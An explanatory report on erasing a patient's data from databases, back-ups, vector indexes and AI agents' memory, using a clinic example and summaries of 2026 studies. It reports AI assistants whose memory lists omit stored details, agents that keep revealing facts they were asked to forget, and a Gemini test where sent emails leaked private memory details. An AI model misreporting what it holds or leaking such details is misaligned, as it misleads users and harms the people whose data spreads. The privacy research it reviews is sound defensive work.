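The mailing contractor has received the clinic's notice and found Mira's file. When an employee presses "delete", the file disappears from the screen, but the software may have changed only one entry in a table. How much of the data remains, and for how long, depends on how the software deletes it.

| Method | What remains | For how long |
|---|---|---|
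| Logical deletion with a "deleted" mark | The whole record, readable by anyone with direct access to the database | Until someone deletes it properly |
| Logical deletion with the database's delete command | The record's bytes, in space the database now treats as free | Until the database reuses the space |
| Physical overwriting | Copies elsewhere, including back-ups | Depends on each copy |
| Expiry of back-ups | The whole record, in every back-up made before the deletion | The retention period, if nobody restores one |
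| Replaying deletions after a restore | The same back-ups, and a list of deleted record numbers | The retention period |
| Cryptographic erasure | Unreadable encrypted data, and any unencrypted copies | The data stay readable until the last copy of the key is gone |

### Logical deletion and overwriting

Logical deletion makes software treat a record as gone without removing its contents. Many applications give every record a field called "deleted" and set it to "yes" when the record is deleted. Staff no longer see the record and can easily reverse a mistake, but anyone who can query the database directly can still read Mira's story.

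A database's delete command removes the record from all query results and frees its space for reuse. The bytes usually stay there until the database overwrites them, which may take anywhere from minutes on a busy system to years on a quiet one. Someone with a copy of the database file and recovery software may be able to read them. Many databases also keep a log of recent changes for crash recovery, and the deleted text can remain in that log for a while.

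Overwriting replaces the stored bytes with zeros or random characters. It works well on magnetic disks but is less reliable on solid-state drives, which write new data to a different place and clear the old data later. Customers of a cloud service usually cannot find out which physical drive held their data.

These leftovers are a fairly small risk for Mira, because reading them takes skill and access to the drive. Back-ups are a bigger problem, because they contain her whole entry in usable form and the clinic keeps them so that it can restore deleted data.

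### What controllers do about back-ups

Half of the authorities that responded in the EDPB's 2025 action raised concerns about back-ups. Many controllers had no procedure for applying erasure requests to back-ups, and many excluded them by default without giving a reason. Some waited until a newer back-up overwrote the old one or a fixed period, such as a month, had passed. Others said they could not change part of a back-up without damaging the rest, or had trouble deleting data from older systems and large cloud services.

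The EDPB accepts that editing a back-up is not always advisable, because an organisation hit by ransomware needs an intact one. An organisation that leaves its back-ups unedited should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, to any system it restores. Some controllers replace the personal data in their back-ups with random characters and keep the structure, which the EDPB lists as good practice. This won't work on back-ups locked against all changes to protect them from attackers.

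Waiting for back-ups to expire seems defensible if the period is short and the organisation keeps to it. However, the EDPB has not yet explained how long an organisation can wait and still erase data "without undue delay", and lists this as a subject for possible guidance. One authority found controllers deleting data in stages over such long periods that it was hard to tell whether they met this requirement.

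### A restore on day 20

Suppose the clinic makes a back-up at 2 a.m. every night and keeps each one for 35 days. At noon on day 0 it deletes Mira's entry from the database. Her entry is still in all 35 existing back-ups, the newest of which is ten hours old.

If the clinic restores its newest back-up on day 20, Mira's entry stays deleted, because that back-up does not contain it. But damage to a database can go unnoticed for weeks. If the clinic discovers on day 20 that malware has been corrupting its records since the afternoon of day 0, it restores the last clean back-up, which is from that morning. Mira's entry had not yet been deleted then, so restoring the back-up brings it back.

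| Day | Without a replayed deletion list | With a replayed deletion list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clinic deletes the entry; 35 back-ups still contain it | The same |
| 20 | The restore puts the entry back in the live database | The clinic deletes the entry again before staff use the database |
| 21 | The new nightly back-up contains the entry | The new nightly back-up does not contain it |
| 35 | The last original back-up expires, but the live database and 15 newer back-ups contain the entry | The last back-up with the entry expires, and no copy is left |
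| 50 | An employee notices the entry and deletes it; 30 back-ups contain it | |
| 85 | The last of those back-ups expires | |

Without the list, Mira's entry lasts until 35 days after somebody notices it. If nobody notices, it lasts indefinitely, because every new back-up copies it again. The clinic may already have told her that it had deleted the entry, which was true at the time.

The list needs only a record number and a date for each deletion, but the clinic must store it outside the database, or the restore would replace it with a version from before Mira's request. The list should also include withdrawals that did not lead to a deletion, because a restore brings back old consent settings too. Her medical record, which the clinic rightly kept, might again show that she permits publication.

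The clinic has to apply the list before it reconnects the restored database to anything else. Otherwise, an automatic export could send Mira's story back to the contractor, and the AI agent could read it again. After day 35, no back-up contains the entry, so the clinic can take the entry's number off the list.

### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure lets the clinic erase Mira's story without editing the back-ups. The clinic's software encrypts the story with a random key before writing it to the database, and stores the key somewhere else. Every back-up therefore contains only the encrypted version. To erase the story, the clinic destroys the key, which makes the live copy and all the back-up copies unreadable at the same time.

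The clinic has to decide what each key covers. One key per person is easy to manage, but destroying Mira's key would also make her medical record unreadable. With one key per object, the clinic can erase the photo and story and keep the rest. This requires many more keys, though a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes. Under either arrangement, the clinic can't erase one patient from a newsletter that features ten unless the software encrypts each patient's part separately. Destroying a key also leaves derived copies readable unless they depend on the same key.

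Keys need their own back-ups, because accidentally losing a key makes the data it encrypts permanently unreadable. These back-ups delay erasure. If the clinic keeps them for seven days, Mira's story remains recoverable until day 7, which is still much better than day 35. Restoring the database on day 20 would bring back only text that nobody can decrypt. The clinic would lose this advantage if it also kept its key back-ups for 35 days.

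A clinic that deletes a key may also leave it recoverable. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored keys in SQLite, a small, widely used database, and found that they could still recover them from the freed space after using its ordinary delete command. They recommend storing keys in hardware built to hold them, or overwriting a key before deleting it.

Destroying the encryption key leaves the encrypted text in place, along with details such as its size and date. The text should stay unreadable for as long as the encryption method remains secure. A more immediate weakness is the search index. Software cannot easily search encrypted text, so an organisation may keep a readable index next to it, which remains readable after the key is destroyed.

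### Vector databases

Many vector databases, which store and search embeddings, use a structure called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) that links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links, getting closer to the query at each step. Removing an embedding could break routes that searches need, so the software often just marks it as deleted. Searches still pass through it but leave it out of the results.

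This matters because inversion software can partly turn an embedding back into text. The software guesses a text, computes its embedding, compares that with the original embedding and corrects the guess, repeating these steps until the two embeddings are close.

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested whether someone who obtained a database's raw files could recover data from deleted entries. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three systems and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, searches no longer returned the deleted articles, but the researchers extracted all 500 of their embeddings from the index file almost unchanged.

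Their evidence on the other two systems is less direct. The FAISS index they used has no delete function, so any application built on it has to hide deleted entries itself. They could not read Weaviate's files and inferred that the embeddings remained because the database grew slightly after the deletion, from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes. The growth shows that Weaviate did not free the space immediately, but it might do so later, since some databases remove entries marked as deleted in batches.

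The researchers then tried to recover information from deleted embeddings of several kinds of data.

| Deleted data | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers |
| 100 real intensive-care records | Almost nothing with the standard inversion software |
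| Photos of 158 people | The right person in 99% of cases |

When the researchers gave the software 200 embeddings of random noise, it often produced names but never a correct one, so the correct surnames were not lucky guesses. The software did badly on real intensive-care notes because it had been trained on Wikipedia-style text. Further training on medical text improved the results, although the best score covers only a selected subset of the records.

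The photo test matched each deleted embedding against other photos of the same people that were still in the database. It did not reconstruct anyone's face, but someone with Mira's deleted embedding and a labelled photo of her from elsewhere could probably use the same kind of matching to establish that she had been in the clinic's collection.

*Ghost Vectors* also concludes, without support from its results, that an attacker does not need to know which model produced the embeddings. The researchers used other models only to check how similar the reconstructed texts were to the originals. When they attacked embeddings from an OpenAI model, the score for overlap with the original text fell from 0.207 to 0.020, where 1 is a perfect match. A clinic cannot rely on this drop for protection, because the name of its embedding model is often public and inversion software is improving.

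An embedding that reveals a patient's surname or diagnosis is information about her, so a holder has to treat it as another copy. Vector databases often store the original text beside the embedding, and the holder has to delete that too.

The simplest remedy is to delete the entry, build a new index from the remaining ones and destroy the old file. The timings in *Ghost Vectors* suggest that this takes about half a minute for 100,000 embeddings, so a clinic could do it every night. Chakraborttii and colleagues list rebuilding as ineffective, but only because they assume that the attacker copied the old file before the rebuild.

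One proposed method is to encrypt the deleted embeddings with a separate key for each user, then destroy the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced recovery to zero. It cannot protect embeddings that somebody extracted earlier, which would include those in an unencrypted back-up. The encrypted entries also stay in the index as noise, and searches found only 90.4% of the correct top ten results. The method makes more sense for a company with billions of embeddings, because rebuilding the index frequently would be expensive.

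### Whether a deleted entry still affects searches

In *Ghost Echoes*, a follow-up from the same college, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) claim that deletion leaves a further trace. They used 500 invented personal records, chose 18 as targets and built the index three times for each target, giving 54 comparisons. Each time, they ran a search that returned the target as the top result, deleted the target and repeated the search.

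Mukkuzhi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after deleting a target record, and measured the distance between the two averages. The median shift was 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger shift in 53 of the 54 comparisons. They conclude that the deleted record still influences what the system retrieves.

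The measurement does not show this. Only the first list includes the target, so the average would move even if the database kept no trace of it. Replacing one of five embeddings moves the average by a fifth of the distance between the old embedding and the new one. A shift of 0.1522 therefore requires only a distance of about 0.76, out of a maximum of 2, which is plausible for two records on similar subjects.

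The rebuild test supports this simpler explanation. Mukkuzhi and colleagues built a fresh index without the deleted records, and the shift was still exactly 0.1522. An index built only from the surviving records has no links left over from the deleted ones, so the result suggests that the shift comes from the records' absence, although the paper interprets it as a failure of rebuilding. The 0.0412 figure is more interesting, because deleting a record outside the top five should not change an exact search, but it could reflect these indexes' use of approximate search.

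*Ghost Echoes* provides good evidence that ordinary deletion hides records from ordinary users. In 270 deletions across five systems, no deleted record appeared among the top 40 results. The clinic's main concern should therefore be who can access the raw files and their back-ups.

### Anonymising data instead of deleting it

The EDPB found that controllers commonly respond to an erasure request by anonymising the data instead of deleting it, often because they want to keep it for statistics. One authority suggested that anonymisation also seems easier to controllers because of the limitations of their systems. The EDPB does not reject the practice, but the resulting data must be truly anonymous.

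Several authorities found controllers that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not count as deletion. An organisation's size did not predict how well it did this, since some mid-sized controllers used strong methods while some large ones used weak masking.

For example, the clinic could not just change "Mira Hansson" to "M. H." and leave her town and illness in the story. Replacing her name with "patient 4471" would not help either, because the clinic could look up the number.

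Controllers asked for clearer guidance, and the EDPB adopted a draft on 7 July. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) provide a framework for judging whether anonymisation has succeeded. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). No final version appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

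Under the draft's relative approach, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A researcher who receives a few coded facts about treatments might be unable to identify anyone. This will rarely help the clinic, which has Mira's medical record and could match the dates and diagnosis to her. To anonymise her story, the clinic would have to remove enough detail that even its own staff could not identify her, which would leave little of the story.

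### When a court forbids deletion

A legal hold is a duty to preserve possible evidence, and it overrides an organisation's normal deletion schedule. In 2025 a hold in a copyright case applied to chats that ChatGPT users had already deleted.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other publishers joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

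OpenAI's later answers did not say whether it would. On 13 May, Wang's two-page *Order* (2025) directed it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. Even if some do, the order also covered chats that users deleted for other reasons.

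According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that used OpenAI's API without an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI put the affected users' chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, instead of deleting them within its usual 30 days.

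The American court order requiring OpenAI to keep deleted chats conflicted with European law. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so the order did not qualify by itself. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it is hard to see why a dispute with American publishers made it necessary to keep the deleted chats of every European consumer.

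The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the account holders were.

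In practice, the order therefore still affects many users outside Europe. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would keep storing data from April to September of that year, and the court's terms set no date for deleting it. The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling at the start of November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI may still have a chat that a user deleted in June 2025 and expected to be gone by July.

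In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, arguing that it had preserved too little and that deletions continued even after the order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the accusations. No ruling on the request had appeared by early December.

If Mira threatened to sue, the clinic could copy the evidence to a restricted folder, note which dispute it relates to, and let the ordinary back-ups expire on schedule. Suspending the expiry of every back-up would preserve the same evidence, but it would also keep the deleted data of every other patient who had asked for erasure.

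## Erasing data from AI agents' memory and from what they have sent on

The clinic can delete Mira's database entry and wait for its back-ups to expire, but its AI agent has also written notes about her and emailed her story to a journalist. The clinic can delete the notes if it can identify them, but it cannot delete the email from the journalist's inbox.

### How an agent's memory grows

An agent's memory is the text and embeddings that it stores and reuses in later sessions. Most memory software builds this memory in a loop. When a message or document arrives, the software searches the store for related memories and gives them to a language model, along with the new material and a few recent messages. The model uses these to write new memories, such as facts, corrections to older facts, session summaries and profiles of people. The software computes an embedding for each new memory and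 stores both. The next search may fetch these memories, and the model then uses them to write more.

Suppose the agent reads Mira's entry on Monday and makes a note of her illness. That evening it summarises the day, and the summary mentions a patient who is willing to talk to the press. On Friday it uses the summary to write a list of press contacts. The list contains a recognisable description of Mira, although the agent did not reread her entry. If the clinic deletes the entry and Monday's note, the summary and the list remain.

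Such memories accumulate quickly. In *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a small language model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages in five long conversations.

Ohrimenko shows that, within a single chat, information can also outlast the message it came from. In the first message, a user tells a model that they live in Paris. The model can see only the last five messages, so it can no longer see the first one when it writes its fourth reply. That reply still reveals the location because it draws on an earlier reply that drew on the first message.

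The same paper reports that deleting a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories left it in the chat, where Copilot used it again. Deleting single prompts in Google's Gemini left replies that indirectly contained the same information. These individual demonstrations prove that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Asking an agent to forget

The obvious step for an employee is to type "forget Mira's story" into the chat. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether requests like this work. They invented 50 conversation histories containing 135 requests in total to forget something. Each history had a control version with small talk in place of the requests, so a system that never stored the fact got no credit for forgetting it.

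To pass, a system had to remember the fact in the control version and stop revealing it after the request, even under five kinds of trick question. It also had to keep three unrelated facts and still learn a new fact of the same type. The best of six memory systems passed two of the 135 requests, and most passed none.

That standard is strict, since a system fails if it loses even one unrelated fact. But the systems also did badly on plain questions about the forgotten facts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, they forgot correctly in only 8.5% to 37.9% of cases.

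In most of the systems, a request to forget something never changes the stored memories. The simplest one saves "please forget my address" as one more message. Another summarizes each stretch of conversation once and never edits the summary. LangMem does delete memories, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. Afterwards, it answered only 20% of questions about unrelated facts correctly. Replacing an old value with a new one seemed to work much better, but the researchers' trick questions often brought back the old value.

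The clinic should therefore delete memories through the software's own delete function and ignore any assurance in the chat that the agent has forgotten.

### What survives deletion in commercial agents

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the delete functions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The researchers invented two people with 83 personal details each, opened free accounts for them and ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. In some accounts the person mentioned the details in ordinary conversation, and in others they pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", as someone might when asking for help with an email. The researchers then deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the details again.

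The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the correct detail after deletion.

| Agent | Conversation, direct questions | Conversation, trick prompts | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, trick prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
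| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, because a detail such as relationship status has few possible values. But ChatGPT also revealed ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa, which are hard to guess. At an earlier stage of the test, when the researchers had deleted the chats but kept the saved memories, direct questions retrieved details from ordinary conversation 35.0% of the time with ChatGPT and 24.8% with Copilot. Deleting the saved memories too reduced ChatGPT's figure by about a quarter and Copilot's by only one percentage point. The same step reduced the figures for Gemini and Claude from about 10% to nearly zero.

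The cause is unclear because outsiders cannot inspect these systems. Delay may explain part of it, since OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete a chat permanently, but a chat waiting for deletion should not be used in answers. Copilot's results differ so much between the two kinds of account that the exact percentages deserve little weight, especially since the test used only two invented people.

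Users also cannot rely on the list of memories a product shows them. On average, the list contained about 20% fewer of the 83 details than direct questions revealed. ChatGPT's list included 39.8% of the details, and asking about each one revealed another 31.3% of them. After ordinary conversations, Gemini and Copilot listed nothing, though both had stored details. Claude showed no such gap. If a clinic employee opens the list and finds no mention of Mira, that is therefore only weak evidence that the product has stored nothing about Mira.

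### Keys that follow the lineage

The clinic has more options if it runs the memory software itself. Ordinary cryptographic erasure of Mira's entry would leave the agent's summary readable, because the summary has its own key. Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, solves this by making each memory's key depend on the keys of the items it came from.

The software first has to know which items those are. When a model writes a memory, Linera records everything in the model's view as a parent of that memory. This includes items that seem irrelevant, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. A model can only copy what it has seen, so if neither Mira's entry nor anything made from it was in view, the new memory cannot have got her story from that entry. It could still contain the story if another source repeated it, or if the model learned it in training.

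For an original item such as Mira's entry, the key is a random-looking value *r* that the software computes from a master secret. For a memory *d* with parents 1 to *m*, the key is

*k_d* = H(*k*₁, …, *k_m*, *r_d*),

where H is a one-way hash function. To read Friday's list of press contacts, the software needs the key of Monday's summary, and to compute that it needs the key of Mira's entry.

To forget the entry, the software must lose the ability to compute its *r* but keep the ability to compute every other entry's. Linera does this with a tree of secrets. In a store with four original items, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the software hashes the master secret in two ways to get secrets 0 and 1. It then hashes secret 0 to get 00 and 01, and secret 1 to get 10 and 11. To forget item 01, it saves secrets 00 and 1, then destroys the master secret, secret 0 and secret 01, a step cryptographers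 call a puncture. It can still compute 10 and 11 from secret 1, but it can no longer compute 01. The real tree has 32 levels, and each puncture adds at most 32 small secrets to the ones the software must keep.

One puncture makes Mira's entry, the note, the summary and the list, which together form her entry's lineage closure, unreadable at once. The clinic does not have to find them, and the puncture also works on encrypted copies in old back-ups. As with any key, a back-up of the master secret would undo the erasure. Linera also encrypts embeddings, in small batches that it rebuilds without the forgotten items.

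### How well it works

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on ten long conversations from a public dataset, using a mid-sized open model to write the memories. They planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, then asked the system to forget the messages that contained them. The attacker had every file and all the current keys.

| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 70 |
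| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| Linera, recording only the three most similar items as parents | 13 |
| Linera, recording everything in view as a parent | 0 |

A secret counts as recovered even if the attacker learned only its topic, for example that someone had a new door code. In all 13 cases in the third row, the attacker learned only the topic. This can be serious, because the topic of a patient's secret could be the diagnosis. With separate keys, the exact secret was still readable in one of the model's own memories in 60 cases.

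The zero follows from the design if the software works properly, so the 67 is more informative. It shows how often an ordinary model copies private details into its notes, where encrypting the original does not protect them.

The same paper describes a trial with mem0, a widely used open-source memory system. The researchers used mem0's delete function to remove every memory about three secrets, and no live memory mentioned them afterwards. But all three were still in mem0's files, partly because mem0 saves the old text of each deleted memory in a history table.

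### The cost of forgetting

Linera also erases memories that contain nothing about the forgotten item, because the item was in view. How much is lost this way depends on how many original messages each memory was drawn from.

Suppose users ask the agent to forget a share *p* of all messages, chosen at random, and a memory has *f* original messages behind it, counting those it inherited through older summaries. The memory survives only if all of them do. Each message survives with probability 1 − *p*, so the memory survives with probability

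(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If users delete 1% of messages, a memory drawn from four messages survives with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.96, so the agent loses about 4% of such memories. For a memory drawn from 137 messages, the probability is 0.99¹³⁷ = 0.25, and the agent loses about 75%.

The measurements roughly agree with the formula. When the mid-sized model summarised whole sessions and also read older summaries, its memories had 181.5 sources on average, and forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the memories. Putting the average into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because the number of sources varies a lot and memories with few sources mostly survive. Applying the formula to each memory separately gives 77.2%. Real requests may erase fewer memories than random ones, because people tend to delete related messages, which often contributed to the same memories.

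A single withdrawal could make the clinic lose many other records. In the run with the small model, forgetting one message erased 58 memories on average and up to 234. If the agent had Mira's entry in its context when it wrote notes about other patients, those notes would become unreadable too.

One remedy is to show the model less at a time. Ameur and colleagues had the small model write memories from short stretches of conversation, without showing it any older memories. Answer quality in the table is a score out of 100 for how much the agent's answers overlapped with the correct ones, measured before any forgetting.

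| What the model sees | Average sources per memory | Memories lost when 1% of messages are forgotten | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages | 2.0 | 2.0% | 23.5 |
| 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.9% | 24.1 |
| 8 messages | 7.0 | 7.0% | 20.7 |
| 16 messages | 11.7 | 12.0% | 18.2 |
| Whole session and older summaries | 126.2 | 64.4% | 12.9 |

The shorter contexts gave better answers as well as smaller losses. The scores come from only 60 questions and a weak model, but the larger model also did better with four messages (31.8) than with whole sessions (27.8), on more than 1,300 questions. This is probably because a model loses fewer details when it condenses less text. The questions were about conversations, though, and an agent that has to notice a pattern across several months may need longer contexts.

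Tracking lineage matters more when contexts are small. The larger model copied 68 of the 71 secrets verbatim into its memories when it processed four messages at a time, and 60 when it processed whole sessions.

Another remedy is re-derivation, where the model rewrites the lost memories from the messages that survive. With whole-session summaries, forgetting 1% of messages cut the larger model's score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the affected sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. The new memories cannot contain the forgotten messages, because the model is not given them. But the clinic can do this only if it has kept the original messages, which conflicts with the usual privacy advice to discard raw data once it is no longer needed. Four-message contexts need much less rewriting, so a clinic that wants to delete old conversations early should prefer them.

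### Withdrawing memories without encryption

Other systems find the derived memories and take them out of use. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that follows the recorded lineage from a deleted item and immediately blocks everything made from it. The software then tries to rebuild some of the blocked memories from material that is still valid, choosing the repairs that are worth the resources they use, and releases a rebuilt memory only if it passes a set of checks. It blocks first because the agent could otherwise keep using the old versions during the rebuilding.

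In the deletion tests, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 89.6% of the affected memories available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which its design guarantees when the lineage is complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the lineage links at random, 17.7% of the affected memories stayed available, and removing 5% raised this to 61.8%. A single missing link hides every memory further down the chain. Linera also needs complete records, because a memory's key can depend only on the parents that the software recorded.

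MemoRepair recovers much less than re-derivation did in the Linera tests. After deletions, it brought back 22.4% of the memories it had marked as repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many of the lost memories were results computed from the deleted record, so nothing remained to rebuild them from.

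Like logical deletion, blocking leaves the text on the disk and in back-ups, and MemoRepair gives no guarantee against someone who reads the files. ForgetAgent, a 2026 system by P. Singhal, comes closer to ordinary deletion. According to Ameur and colleagues, it deletes items across the layers of an agent's memory and issues receipts, but it lacks encryption that would protect against later theft of the storage. A receipt is useful evidence that the deletion software ran, but it will not list copies the software did not look for.

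The clinic's most pressing risk is that the agent repeats Mira's story to somebody else, and blocking the files prevents that on the first day. The clinic can then delete the blocked files and let the back-ups expire. A small clinic with no lineage records can take the cruder option of wiping the agent's whole memory and letting it start again from the current database. That loses anything the agent learned that nobody recorded elsewhere, but nobody has to judge which notes concern Mira. Before the wipe, the clinic should save the list of people the agent has written to, because it may not be stored anywhere else.

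### When the agent finds the story again

An agent whose memory has been erased can still read the charity's web page and write new notes from it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by separating three routes to a piece of information: the model's weights, the agent's memory and its tools. Removing the information from one route leaves the other two open.

Lin and colleagues' experiments provide less evidence about memory than the title suggests. They took two models that could answer questions about invented authors, changed the weights to suppress some of those facts, and then connected a memory store. The models' answers about the suppressed authors moved closer to the original answers in five of six cases, and Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore access to forgotten knowledge. But according to a caption in the paper, the shared memory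 held no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the memory could not have supplied the facts, and the higher scores may reflect better-worded guesses, since the scoring counts matching words. None of the three methods they tested deletes anything from memory.

The clinic should still apply its suppression list to what the agent reads as well as to what employees upload, at least until the charity has taken the page down.

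### Copies that leave through tools

Tool-using agents can leave copies of forgotten details in caches, logs and outside services. Xie and colleagues name this as a gap in their benchmark. Some copies, such as an email attachment, are obvious, but others are easy to overlook. If the agent searches the web for Mira's illness and home town, the search company receives both. If the agent's model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives every prompt that includes her notes.

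Jarin and colleagues tested whether stored memories get into emails. Gemini was the only one of their five agents that sent emails by itself during the experiments. They used prompts designed to draw out personal details and counted a leak only if the email sent contained a detail that was absent from the current session and so must have come from memory. The leak rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked less often, at 10%.

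The test shows that an agent's email can contain private details that the person giving the instruction never mentioned. An employee who remembers asking the agent to "reply to the journalist" may not know that the reply included Mira's story. The 31.9% figure is not an estimate for everyday emails, because the prompts were adversarial and the test covered one product with its memory switched on.

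No deletion method for memory can reach these copies. Ameur and colleagues exclude from Linera's guarantee anything copied out of the system before the request. If the agent had instead sent a link to a page on the clinic's server, the clinic could have taken the page down. A link does not help once the recipient has downloaded the photo, but it works for recipients who never open it or who view the page once without saving the photo.

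### Revoking an access token

An access token is a code that lets software use another service without the account's password. Suppose the clinic gave the charity's agent a token for its folder of patient stories. When Mira withdraws her consent, the clinic can revoke the token so the agent can no longer open the folder.

Revoking access can take effect late, because some services accept any correctly signed token until it expires instead of checking with a central server each time somebody presents one. If tokens last an hour and the clinic revokes access at 10:00, such a service would keep accepting a token issued at 9:50 until 10:50. Organisations also forget tokens, and Ding and colleagues warn that a saved credential can keep working long after the user meant it to lapse.

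Revoking access stops new reads but does not delete data that an agent has already read. If the charity's agent read Mira's story last week, the story is still in its memory, along with anything the agent has made from it. This can mislead the clinic, because its settings page will correctly show that the charity no longer has access.

Revoking a token too early can make deletion harder. If the clinic's own agent saved a draft about Mira in an outside document service, software needs a working token to delete the draft through the same connection. The clinic should therefore immediately block the agent from reading and sending, then use the connection to delete what it can, and revoke the token last.

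It also needs to cancel anything the agent has planned. The agent may have set a reminder to contact the journalist again next Tuesday, or left a half-finished message in a queue. Ding and colleagues count such triggers and open commitments as part of an agent's stored state, though few people would call them memories. If the clinic deletes only the notes, the reminder could still prompt the agent to write to the journalist.

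### Logging what the agent sends

To find the copies an agent has already sent out, the clinic needs a log of each outgoing email, search and tool call. Each entry has to list which stored items were in the model's context when the model wrote it. A log of employees' instructions would not be enough, as the Gemini test shows.

This extends Linera's rule about parents to outgoing data. Each email becomes another item in the lineage, and its parents are everything the agent had in view when writing it. When Mira withdraws consent, the software can list every message the agent wrote while her entry, or anything made from it, was in view. Ding and colleagues likewise argue that external commitments must remain traceable to the internal records that authorised them.

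A log entry for the journalist's email might contain:

- the time and the tool used
- the recipient's address
- the number of the sent message, so that an employee can open it
- the numbers of the database entries and memories in view

The list will include false alarms. An order for bandages would be on it if Mira's notes were in the agent's context when it wrote the order. If an agent reads whole sessions at once, the list could include most of a week's correspondence. Small contexts also reduce false alarms, because each message then has fewer possible sources. An employee still has to open the flagged messages to see which ones mention Mira.

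The clinic should record the log at the point where messages leave its systems, rather than rely on the agent to write it. An agent that condenses its memories could drop the record, and one that is mistaken about what it sent would record the wrong information. Logging at that point also covers tools that bypass the memory software. It would not cover a personal agent that an employee connected through their own account, because that agent's traffic never passes through the clinic's systems.

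### Deletion messages between agents

With such a log, the clinic could in principle notify other organisations' agents automatically. The clinic's agent would attach an item number and the address for later notices when it first shares Mira's story. When she withdraws, the clinic's software would send the number to everyone who received the item, and each recipient's software would delete its copies and pass the message on.

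The receiving software should handle this message as a command to its memory store, without having a language model interpret it. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would probably ignore a plain-language request or delete the wrong things. As with ActivityPub's Delete messages, the software also has to check that the sender supplied the item, or anyone could delete the record of an unpaid invoice. It should set the item aside briefly before erasing it, so that a person can reverse a mistake.

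Two widely used protocols could carry such messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents give each other tasks. Neither protocol's 2025 specifications define an instruction to delete data that the other side has already received.

| Action | Effect on future transfers | Effect on data already received | In the 2025 specifications |
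|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a token | Stops them, sometimes after a delay | None | Left to separate sign-in standards |
| Cancelling a task | Stops work on that task | None | MCP and A2A |
| Reporting that a source has changed | None | The recipient may read it again, but need not delete its old copy | MCP only |
| Requesting deletion | None | The recipient should delete its copies | Neither |

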